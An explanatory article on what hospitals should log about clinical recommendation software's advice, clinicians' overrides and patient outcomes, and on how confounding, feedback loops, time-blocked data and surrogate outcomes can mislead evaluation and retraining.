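# Recording treatment outcomes to evaluate and retrain clinical recommendation systems

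## How treatment recommendations, decisions and outcomes form a loop

A clinical recommendation system is software that suggests a treatment for a particular patient or estimates a risk to guide the choice of treatment. For example, general practitioners in the United Kingdom use QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, when deciding whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Developers build most of these systems from the records of past patients, and each system's use produces new records. If a hospital stores what the software advised, what the clinician did and how the patient fared, its staff can use the outcomes to check the advice and train the next version. Earlier advice then influences later advice through the treatments patients received.

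### One patient's path through the loop

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman with asthma arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. A nurse enters her age, oxygen level and other illnesses, which make up her recorded state. The software estimates a 3% risk of death within 30 days and recommends home treatment, as it does for anyone whose estimated risk is below 5%. The doctor on duty is concerned by the sound of her breathing and admits her anyway. A clinician's decision to reject or modify a recommendation is called an override. On the ward she gets intravenous antibiotics and close monitoring, and 30 days later she is alive. Her outcome is survival at 30 days, a measurement time the hospital set in advance.

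A feedback record stores all of this, linking the system's inputs and advice to the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. At the end of the year, an analyst uses her record and several thousand others to evaluate the system, and a developer fits a new model to the same records. Her case can mislead both of them. The analyst counts the low predicted risk as a good prediction because the patient survived, even if she would have died if treated at home. Unless the developer's new model accounts for her hospital admission, her survival adds to the evidence that pneumonia is not very dangerous for people with asthma.

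*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model that predicted pneumonia deaths and was meant to identify low-risk patients for treatment at home. The model gave patients with asthma low risks because hospitals had often given such patients effective intensive care. If doctors had acted on the scores and sent them home, the patients would probably have fared worse than the model predicted.

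The invented woman's record doesn't show what would have happened to her if she had been treated at home. In statistics, a potential outcome is the outcome a patient would have under a given treatment, whether or not she receives it. The woman's potential outcome under admission, usually written Y(1), is survival. Nobody will ever observe her potential outcome under home treatment, Y(0).

A policy is a rule that determines which treatment each kind of patient gets, or with what probability. "Admit if the predicted risk is 5% or more" is a policy, and so is the unwritten habit of the doctors on the ward. The propensity is the probability that a patient with given recorded features receives a given treatment. If doctors admitted 180 of 200 patients whose records look like hers, the propensity for admission was 0.9, and only the other 20 provide data on how patients like her do at home. Those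 20 are unlikely to be a fair sample, because doctors presumably sent home the patients who looked strongest. This is confounding, the distortion that occurs when a factor affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare.

### Predicting a risk and recommending a treatment

A risk prediction is based on how similar patients have usually fared. The predicted chance holds only if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before, as van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From algorithms to action*. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the risk "under current care" and use QRISK3 as one example. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so a person can appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

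A recommendation implies that this patient will do better with the treatment than without it, which is a stronger claim than a risk prediction. It is a claim about cause and effect because it compares two potential outcomes for the same person. Using a risk model to make that comparison can give absurd results. Van Geloven and colleagues entered a smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 120 into the PREDICT equations, which researchers in New Zealand had fitted to more than 400,000 people. Her predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 11% with blood-pressure medication and 8% without it. The difference probably arose because people on medication had a history of high blood pressure that the model left out, so it is not a reason for her to stop the tablets.

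A clinic that estimates risk correctly can still treat the wrong patients if it chooses them by risk alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, contrasts choosing people by their baseline risk with choosing them by how much the intervention would help them. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients and enough of a drug for 100. Half the patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack without the drug and 28% with it; the other half have a 12% risk without it and 6% with it. Treating the high-risk half prevents two heart attacks, while treating the low-risk half prevents six.

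van Amsterdam and colleagues give a case from lung cancer in which the ranking by risk runs directly against the benefit. A model that predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour will correctly give patients with fast-growing tumours a poor prognosis. A clinician might then spare them palliative radiotherapy, on the assumption that they will not live long enough to gain from it. But fast-growing tumours are the ones more susceptible to radiation.

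Some researchers think this criticism of ordinary risk models has gone too far. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to colleagues who had called non-causal prediction models potentially futile or harmful. They say such models are meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not to show what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. That seems right, if incomplete, and van Geloven and colleagues themselves accept risk models for care planning and psychological support. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, argue that causal methods may be unnecessary for a model that only estimates a probability, but become essential once the estimate influences treatment, directly or indirectly. Indirect influence is common in hospitals, where even a forecast of 3% risk gives a doctor a reason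 to send the patient home.

### Judging the system and retraining it

Outcomes can be used to evaluate a system or to train it, and mistakes have different consequences in the two cases. A wrong evaluation misleads the people who decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the system, but it does not change the software, and a better analysis of the same records may still correct the error. Training changes the software, so a mistake affects the advice that the next patients get and, through their treatment, the next round of records.

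Evaluators most often report three measures:

- **Discrimination (AUC)** is how well a score ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Say two patients die, with predicted risks of 30% and 8%, and three survive, with 10%, 5% and 2%. That makes six pairs of one who died and one who survived. In five of the six the patient who died had the higher score, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.
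- **Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should have the event. Halving every score would leave the AUC untouched and ruin the calibration.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of patients without the event whom the system nevertheless flags. If 900 of 1,000 patients survive and the software flags 90 of those 900 as likely to die, the rate is 10%. Suppose it also flags 80 of the 100 who die. Then 90 of its 170 flags, more than half, are false alarms, because survivors are so much more numerous.

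The AUC, calibration plots and false positive rates all compare a prediction with what happened under the treatment the patient actually got. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) therefore object, in *AI as an intervention*, that a measure such as the AUC has no connection to how using the model affects patients. In the pneumonia case, suppose the software predicts a 3% risk of death for each of 100 patients with asthma, doctors admit them all, and three die. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but if 15 of the patients would have died at home, the recommendation to treat them at home was a bad one. None of the three measures, calculated from these records, would show that.

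### Kinds of feedback loop

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, a 2025 paper, describes the loop mathematically. For patient *i*, the current model computes a risk *Rᵢ* from the recorded features *Xᵢ*. The patient gets the treatment if *Rᵢ* reaches a threshold *Cᵢ*, and the outcome *Yᵢ* follows. Because the model adapts to earlier patients, *Rᵢ* also depends on their features and outcomes. In this framework, one patient's treatment has no direct effect on a later patient's health, but it can change the later patient's predicted risk and therefore her treatment.

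Decisions can also feed back in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. Its examples come mostly from outside medicine.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
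| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Two of these loops matter most when the decision is a treatment. In the outcome loop, for example, a patient receives a drug because of a high risk score, and the drug prevents the stroke that the score predicted. The effect of a recommendation on the outcome later used to judge it is called performativity. Pagan and colleagues add that the loop closes only if someone reuses that outcome, for instance to retrain or validate the model.

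The other is their ML model loop, or training-data loop. Structural heart disease, an example from Joshi and colleagues, shows how it could arise. Doctors diagnose the condition with an echocardiogram, an expensive scan, so only patients who have had one have a confirmed result. Developers are now training models to detect the disease from the much cheaper electrocardiogram. If such a model were used to decide who gets the scan, its recommendations would determine which patients the next version could be trained on.

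Feedback can cause harm, but it can also correct errors. In a simulated video recommender, Pagan and colleagues found that a sampling loop shrank one of two user groups from 504 to 89 out of 1,000. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interest in a video, and a feature loop gradually removed the error as new clicks came in. Their review of 24 papers on algorithmic fairness is less encouraging for medicine, since they listed only one under the outcome loop.

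### Leeds and the learning health system

Doctors were checking a computer's advice against outcomes by 1971, when the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his team at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. They entered each patient's symptoms and signs, and the program calculated the probability of each of several diseases. The team kept these results from the ward doctors and compared them with the final diagnosis, which surgeons usually made during an operation. The program was right in about 92% of 304 cases, while the most senior clinician on each case was right in about 80%.

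Feedback on outcomes may also have changed how the doctors worked. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the share of appendices that perforated before operation fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that clinicians had gained from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with the computer.

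Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried to separate these influences in a study of eight centres and 16,737 patients, whom they followed until discharge or death. Overall, the first doctor's diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% before the computers arrived to 65.3% afterwards. In four of the centres, some doctors got only a structured paper form, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Accuracy reached 64.8% with both the form and a computer, so more than half of that gain came with the form alone. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.34), and a comparison of two periods cannot rule out the effects of other changes between them.

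Later tests were less favourable to the software. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) compared two versions of the program with clinicians on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original version was right in 48–59% of cases and an amended version in 56–62%, against 65% for the clinicians. Yet in a review the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the system, and credited much of the effect to the structured forms and to feedback. Better outcomes after a hospital introduces a system are therefore weak evidence that its advice is good. Treatment recommendations are even harder to evaluate than diagnoses, because a surgeon can see whether an appendix was inflamed but not how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

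The broader ambition of learning from all routine care took shape in the United States. The Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), the summary of a 2006 workshop, called for a system that gets people the right care and then "captures the results for improvement". Participants complained that randomised trials take too long, cost too much and leave doubts about which patients the results apply to. They had a good example of the alternative in research that used the health provider Kaiser Permanente's prescription and patient records to identify a raised risk of heart attack with the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), a finding that contributed to the drug's withdrawal. The workshop did not settle what should count as evidence once trials were no longer the only source. Adoption has been slow, and in *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI*,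 a paper from late 2025, Curcin, Delaney and colleagues still see the idea as the right setting for medical AI but acknowledge that many institutions have put only parts of it in place.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the gap between accurate predictions and good treatment decisions is causal in origin, so neither more data nor more flexible algorithms will close it. Records of past care exposed the danger of rofecoxib, but they also made asthma appear to protect patients with pneumonia. When does recorded experience improve recommendations, and when does it mislead?

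## What must be recorded for each recommendation

Analysts can correct many faults in a feedback record, but they cannot recover facts that nobody stored. If a hospital records only the recommendation and the outcome, for instance, no statistical method will show whether the patient took the drug. The system's designers therefore have to decide early which questions they will want to answer.

The table shows a complete but fictional feedback record. The patient is a 58-year-old man with untreated high blood pressure who sees his general practitioner (GP) on 3 March 2026. The clinic chose in advance to measure the outcome as his systolic pressure 30 days after this visit.

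| Field | Invented entry | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Age 58; systolic pressure 156 mmHg, measured at 10:31; normal kidney function, from a blood test on 12 January; smoking status missing, so the software filled in "non-smoker" | Whether bad advice came from the model or from wrong or old data |
| Model version | 4.2, installed on 9 February | Whether an update made the advice better or worse |
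| Recommendation and alternatives | Amlodipine 5 mg once a day; runner-up losartan 50 mg | Whether the doctor's preferred treatment was among the options |
| Probability of the recommendation | 0.7 (losartan 0.3); the two scored almost equally, so the software picked at random | How much weight the case deserves when estimating the results of a different policy |
| Whether shown, when and to whom | Yes, at 10:43, to the GP only | Whether the advice had any effect, as distinct from the treatment |
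| Response and reason | Modified at 10:47: "worried about ankle swelling, start low" | Whether the doctor disagreed, missed the advice or knew something the software lacked |
| Treatment given | Amlodipine 2.5 mg once a day, first dose on 5 March | Which treatment the outcome belongs to |
| Later treatments | A second doctor raised the dose to 5 mg on 17 March | Whether the first decision or a later one produced the outcome |
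| Outcome | Systolic pressure 138 mmHg on 2 April, clinic reading | How the patient fared |
| Reason for anything missing | No repeat kidney test: the patient missed the appointment | Whether a gap is an accident or a sign of how the patient was doing |

The man's blood pressure fell by 18 mmHg. He took no amlodipine for the first two days, 2.5 mg for the next 12 and 5 mg for the last 16. Someone who had only the recommendation and the outcome would not know this and would credit the fall to 5 mg of amlodipine.

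### Inputs, versions and probabilities

A patient's chart at the end of the year does not reliably show what data the software had in March. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. When recent step counts arrived late, the software used estimates instead. Nobody logged the estimates, and the true counts overwrote them on arrival, so researchers could no longer reconstruct how the app had reached those decisions.

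The age of each input should also be recorded. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern is testing BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, and logs every prediction. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) used the log to study patients whose circulation failed within eight hours of a prediction. The predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for a sign that the patient was improving. Tests before deployment had suggested only a minor effect, partly because they excluded periods when measurements were missing.

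The version number identifies the code that made each recommendation. During a pilot of MiWaves, an app meant to help people cut down on cannabis, the developers found a bug that made the software get the time of day wrong. They fixed it while the study was running, gave the corrected program a new version number and logged the change, so Ghosh and colleagues can tell which decisions came from the faulty code.

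Many systems always give the same advice for the same inputs. Their probability field holds a 1, which is still worth storing because it shows that no chance was involved. In the invented record, the software had a 0.7 chance of recommending amlodipine. This differs from the propensity, the patient's chance of actually getting amlodipine, which also depends on the doctor. Analysts usually have to estimate the propensity. For software that makes random choices, Ghosh and colleagues also want developers to store the random seed, the number needed to rerun a choice and get the same result.

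### Who saw the advice, and what they did with it

Suppose the software recommends a blood pressure drug for 400 patients. The clinic shows doctors the recommendation for 200 randomly chosen patients and records it without showing it for the other 200. Doctors prescribe the drug to 150 patients in the first group and 100 in the second. Blood pressure falls by an average of 12 mmHg in patients who get the drug and 4 mmHg in those who don't, and in this example the drug accounts for the whole difference.

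The average fall is (150 × 12 + 50 × 4) / 200 = 10 mmHg where doctors saw the advice and (100 × 12 + 100 × 4) / 200 = 8 mmHg where they did not. The drug therefore adds 8 mmHg to the fall in a patient who takes it, but displaying the advice adds only 2 mmHg to the average fall, because it changed a quarter of the decisions. If nobody records who saw the advice, the analyst has 250 treated and 150 untreated patients and can estimate the effect of the drug but not the effect of displaying the advice.

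This field is easy to get wrong because software can produce advice that never reaches anyone. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. The hospital stopped passing those alarms on, so an alarm logged in that hour is no longer one that a doctor received. At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that predicts worsening tetanus, but the alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patient. An analyst who knew only that "a clinician" had seen them might look for an effect on treatment that the study's design made unlikely.

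The clinician's response is hard to record completely. *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the international health-data standards body HL7, lets a hospital's record system send the recommendation software a message when a user accepts or overrides its advice. The message includes the time and can include a reason from a list and a free-text comment. But if the user ignores the advice, the record system sends nothing, so a developer who relies on these messages can't tell whether a doctor read the advice and moved on or never noticed it.

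"Accepted" and "overridden" also don't cover everything that doctors do. In a 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the software's most serious warnings. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A yes-or-no field would misdescribe the cases where clinicians partly followed the advice, including that of the hypothetical GP who chose the recommended drug at half the dose.

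Some overrides are postponements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease, counted 742 overrides in 1,243 alerts. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that the doctor would repeat the measurement. Some of those patients may have received the drug at the next visit, which only the field for later treatments would show.

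### Two published lists

A team led from Duke University's Margolis Center for Health Policy drew up a list of necessary data in March 2022, with US regulation in mind. Zusterzeel, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled Clinical Decision and Diagnostic Support Tools Using Real-World Data*, named four elements that an evaluation of software in use will generally need:

- the model's output, such as a risk score or a suggested action;
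- the observed outcome, or something else to compare the output with, such as expert opinion;
- the model's inputs, including a check that they match the patient's true condition;
- demographic variables, so that analysts can compare subgroups.

To judge the effect on patients, they added whether and how the professional acted on the output, and what other care might have influenced the outcome. They added these because treatment prompted by a correct score can make the score look wrong, a problem known as performativity, which they called "confounding by medical intervention". They knew of no clear solution, but thought evaluators would at least need to know what the doctors did and when.

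The demographic entry is a useful addition to the invented record because a clinic may want to know whether the model's advice works equally well for different ethnic groups, even if ethnicity isn't an input. However, the 2022 list has no entry for the model's version or the probability of its advice. This may be because, as far as the team knew, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet authorised any tool that kept learning while in use.

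MedLog, the logging standard that Noori and colleagues propose, has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, intermediate results, outputs, outcomes and user feedback. The software opens a record when a model starts to run, so a record exists even if the model crashes. Other systems can add to it later under the same identifier, for example with a reading taken at 30 days. MedLog has no separate field for whether anyone saw the advice or for the probability of a recommendation. It also puts the doctor's actions and the patient's health together under "outcomes", to be filled in "when feasible". A hospital that adopted MedLog for treatment recommendations would benefit from recording the doctor's actions and the patient's health separately.

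### What a shared dataset has to keep

Hospitals often remove detail from records before sharing them, for example by replacing exact readings with ranges. How much they can remove depends on what the recipients want to estimate. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) worked out the exact condition a release must meet for off-policy evaluation, that is, estimating how one policy would perform using data gathered under another.

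Let *h* stand for everything recorded about a patient before the decision. The old policy gave treatment *a* to such a patient with probability μ(*a* | *h*), and the new one would give it with probability π(*a* | *h*). The evaluation weight is

w(*h*, *a*) = π(*a* | *h*) / μ(*a* | *h*).

If the old policy gave every relevant treatment some chance of being chosen, and its choices depended only on *h*, the average outcome under the new policy equals the average of *w* × *Y* in the old data. Lee and colleagues prove that a simplified dataset is guaranteed to support this calculation if and only if, for each treatment, all the patients it groups together have the same weight.

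For example, suppose a hospital releases data on 200 patients under the single label "systolic 140–159". Half were below 150. The old policy treated half of each group at random, and the new one would treat only patients at 150 or above. The weight for treatment is 0 / 0.5 = 0 below 150 and 1 / 0.5 = 2 from 150 up, so the label merges patients whom the evaluation needs to keep apart. In the released data, 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones reached their target pressure. Two quite different situations would produce those figures:

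| | Success below 150 (treated / untreated) | Success at 150 or above (treated / untreated) | Success under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug helps only the higher group | 70% / 70% | 50% / 10% | (70 + 50) / 2 = 60% |
| Drug helps only the lower group | 90% / 50% | 30% / 30% | (50 + 30) / 2 = 40% |

In the first situation the new policy does as well as treating everyone, with half the prescriptions, but in the second it does no better than treating no one. Adding more patients under the same label would not show which situation is true. The hospital could find out by adding a yes-or-no entry for whether the pressure was at least 150, and could still keep the exact readings private.

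Lee and colleagues tried the idea on 24 tasks built from a video recommender's data. They split each coarse record into as many as 64 categories, chosen to separate users with different weights. This narrowed the range of possible answers to "which policy is better?" by a median of 93%, compared with 26–30% when they split the records at random or by general user features. The test was easier than one in a hospital would be, because the researchers had set the old policy themselves and knew its probabilities. Doctors' choices also depend on things that are never recorded, a problem that no rule about releasing recorded data can fix.

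### Why timestamps matter

Grouping data into blocks of time can lose timing details. A later version of HeartSteps used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, and Lee and colleagues checked whether grouped data could show if a person was above or below it. They took 6,590 moments from the first HeartSteps study and grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into blocks. They could not tell in 6–7% of cases with five-minute blocks, and in 33–51% with 30-minute blocks, depending on where those blocks started. Storing the 40-minute total as well resolved every case.

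Reinforcement learning can train software to choose the series of treatments that gives the best long-term result. Most researchers who apply it to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, divide patient records into four-hour blocks. Suppose a nurse gives fluids at 09:00 and the patient's blood pressure has recovered by 11:00. Her average blood pressure for 08:00 to 12:00 includes the recovery, so she seems healthier than she was when the treatment was chosen. Tang, Yao and colleagues studied this kind of misalignment in sepsis data in *Off by a beat* (2026). The recommended remedy is to describe the patient using data from the block before the one in which she was treated.

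Averaging measurements over fixed time blocks can introduce its own error, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) showed with insulin in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. For example, a patient's glucose might average 8 mmol/L from 04:00 to 08:00 and jump to 14 at 09:10. A nurse raises the insulin at 09:24, and the glucose falls to 9 by 10:30. In four-hour blocks, the nurse raises the insulin after a reading of 8 and the next average is 11.5, so the insulin appears to have raised the glucose.

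Frost and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 occasions when staff raised the insulin after a high reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 when staff cut or stopped it after a low one. Grouping the records into time blocks reversed the apparent order of each reading and the insulin change that followed in more than 70% of these cases, and longer blocks reversed more.

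To see whether this harms patients, the team used a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. They made insulin decisions for 30 virtual patients at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, then trained three algorithms on the resulting data. Algorithms trained on data grouped into four-hour blocks scored up to 60% worse than those trained on the original times, and worse than the policy that had generated the data. A hospital running the usual checks would have missed this, because off-policy evaluation on the grouped data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

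The simulated decisions came at random times, but real staff act faster when a patient gets worse, so the loss in a hospital could be larger or smaller. The results from sepsis are less clear. Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall in one set-up, but the pattern varied between set-ups.

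A feedback record needs at least four timestamps: when staff took each measurement, when it reached the software, when the advice appeared and when the patient got the treatment. The original times are worth keeping because an analyst can group them later but can't recover them from grouped data. For phones and wearables, Ghosh and colleagues recommend using the device's own clock, because a server's timestamp includes any delay in transmission.

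### Practical obstacles

Software can automatically fill in roughly the first half of the record, from the inputs to the time of display. The main burden is storage. BEACON makes a new prediction every five minutes, and 212 patients in Bern produced 223,840 records. The hospital saved space by storing pointers to the patient database instead of copies of the data. This works only if nobody edits the entries the pointers lead to; otherwise the HeartSteps problem recurs.

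Outcomes are harder to record because patients also get care elsewhere. If the invented patient has a stroke while visiting another city, his GP's system may never receive a record of it. Zusterzeel and colleagues note that linking databases is slow and expensive, and generally requires an identifier for each patient, which de-identified data lack. The United States has a national framework for exchanging records, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Improve healthcare data capture at the source*, an undated policy memo, describes participation as "spotty" and says the framework doesn't yet allow exchanges solely for research. Noori and colleagues suggest storing the strength of each link along with the outcome. A doctor's statement that she gave the drug because of the advice is better evidence than two entries close in time.

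Billing affects what staff write down. The memo argues that because hospitals earn money by logging procedures and diagnoses, their documentation serves reimbursement better than accuracy. Zusterzeel and colleagues give the example of pressure ulcers, which nurses prevent by changing a patient's position. The record will usually include the drugs a patient gets but may omit the repositioning. An analyst would then see a high-risk patient who apparently got no preventive care and did well anyway.

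Clinicians often explain overrides in free text. Doctors left 98 comments on the kidney-disease alert, some saying that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that the decision belonged to another physician. In a Stanford Hospital pilot of a deterioration alert, staff could tick boxes for causes and actions but still typed 778 entries under "Other". *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* tested whether a language model could sort those entries into themes. A short list of reasons with room for a comment seems a fair compromise, provided someone reads the comments and adds recurring reasons to the list.

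Every extra question also takes time from clinicians, who, according to the memo, already feel "crushed by the burden of documentation". If a clinic requires a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting it, accepting is quicker, and the record may overstate how often doctors agree. HL7 allows a doctor to override without giving a reason. An entry of "no reason given" is less informative than a real explanation, but more accurate than a reason the doctor chose only because it was first on the list.

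## Outcomes and the signals used in their place

The fictional record in the previous section ends with a blood pressure of 138 mmHg. Blood pressure matters to the patient mainly because high blood pressure can lead to a stroke or heart attack, and 30 days is too soon to know whether he will have one. His blood pressure is a surrogate outcome, a quicker or easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. Developers also judge recommendations by other substitutes, namely clinicians' overrides and the scores of an AI judge. An AI judge is a model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria.

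The definition of an outcome has to specify what counts, who measures it and when. The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, conducted in 16 Kenyan clinics, is a good model. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the software telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians, who also did not know, then reviewed each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree.

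Clinicians who had the software were more likely to write an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71), so it might have been judged a success under a looser definition. But treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not demonstrate that the software reduced treatment failure, though a modest benefit is possible.

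### Time horizon and attribution

Which of two treatments looks better can depend on when outcomes are measured. Suppose 100 patients with heart disease have an operation and 100 similar patients take tablets. After 30 days, four of the surgical patients and one of those on tablets have died. After two years, the totals are 10 and 20. The operation looks four times as dangerous at 30 days, but by two years it has halved the number of deaths. An evaluator who chooses the date after seeing the results can therefore choose which treatment looks better.

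A longer wait makes it harder to attribute the result to one decision. In the fictional record, a second doctor changed the dose within 30 days. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, suggest measures such as blood pressure at 30 days and hospital admission within 90. They point out that a heart failure patient who improves on a new drug may have improved because of a change in another drug or the natural course of the disease. Working out how much each factor contributed requires comparing the patient with similar patients.

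Even a well-defined event can be difficult to find in health records. Heart attacks have internationally agreed diagnostic criteria, but Marra, Franklin and Abernethy (2024) note in *How should we think about monitoring the effect of AI-based tools* that records often include the symptoms, electrocardiograms and blood markers needed for diagnosis inconsistently or not at all. Two analysts could therefore count different numbers of heart attacks in the same hospital.

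### How many devices have outcome evidence

Public evidence about patient outcomes is scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, 12 had posted results, and 3 (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes. A trial qualified as patient-centred if its main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead measured diagnostic accuracy or a surrogate outcome, and three measured aspects of the care process, such as workflow.

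The count has some weaknesses. The researchers found the trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after authorisation, and they acknowledge that manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. Their table also lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. The total number of authorisations depends on the counting method too. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, count 1,430 by the end of 2025, although three devices would still be about 0.2% of that. The figures show a general lack of outcome evidence, but they reveal very little about treatment recommendations, because most of the devices are radiology tools and only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment.

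### The case for substitutes

Outcome studies are slow and need many patients. Suppose a clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 140 patients in each group to detect a 5 mmHg difference in blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 15. It needs about 10,800 in each group to detect a fall in strokes from 2.0% to 1.5%, and it has to wait for the strokes to happen. Simulations suggested that the Kenyan researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

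A substitute for an outcome can reveal a benefit that a study of the outcome itself would miss. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that simulated cancer-screening trials had, on average, a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the number of advanced cancers and a 37% chance of detecting one on cancer deaths. Speed also matters to patients, because a clinic that takes two years to discover a harmful recommendation keeps treating people badly until then.

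Overrides and AI judges' scores arrive even faster. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician looking after 200 chronically ill patients responds to 400–600 recommendations a week. AI judges can assess text that clinicians have no time to read. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week.

### Surrogate outcomes

A system that learns from laboratory values could wrongly favour torcetrapib, because the drug raises HDL cholesterol and people with higher HDL tend to have less heart disease. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review, describes a trial that randomised 15,067 patients to a statin with or without torcetrapib. The drug raised HDL by 72%, but the trial ended early because more of the patients taking it died or had cardiovascular events. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of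 1.2 percentage points in cardiovascular events and 0.4 in deaths over a median of 550 days.

A recommendation system trained to raise HDL would recommend torcetrapib to all of 1,000 such patients, and each new round of HDL results would appear to confirm the advice. But about 12 more patients would have a cardiovascular event, and four more would die, than without the drug.

Other drugs improve a surrogate without any visible effect on survival. Aliskiren lowered NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, over 12 months in patients with heart failure, but made no difference to deaths or hospital admissions. That trial could have been too small to detect a benefit, but *Drug Discovery and Development for Heart Failure Using Multi-Omics Approaches*, which describes it, also cites an analysis of 16 large trials. The analysis found that changes in this family of markers were modestly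 correlated with hospital admissions and not with deaths from all causes. Singh and colleagues would still count a 40% fall in BNP, a marker from the same family, as confirmation that a doctor was right to accept a recommendation.

A surrogate can fail because a drug has many effects on the body and the surrogate measures only one of them. For instance, doctors once gave patients drugs after heart attacks to suppress irregular heartbeats. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased sudden deaths.

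Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for have developed a test for surrogates. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes its three levels of evidence. The weakest is biological plausibility. The second is evidence that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. HDL cholesterol had the first two levels of evidence, but torcetrapib, which raised it, still increased deaths.

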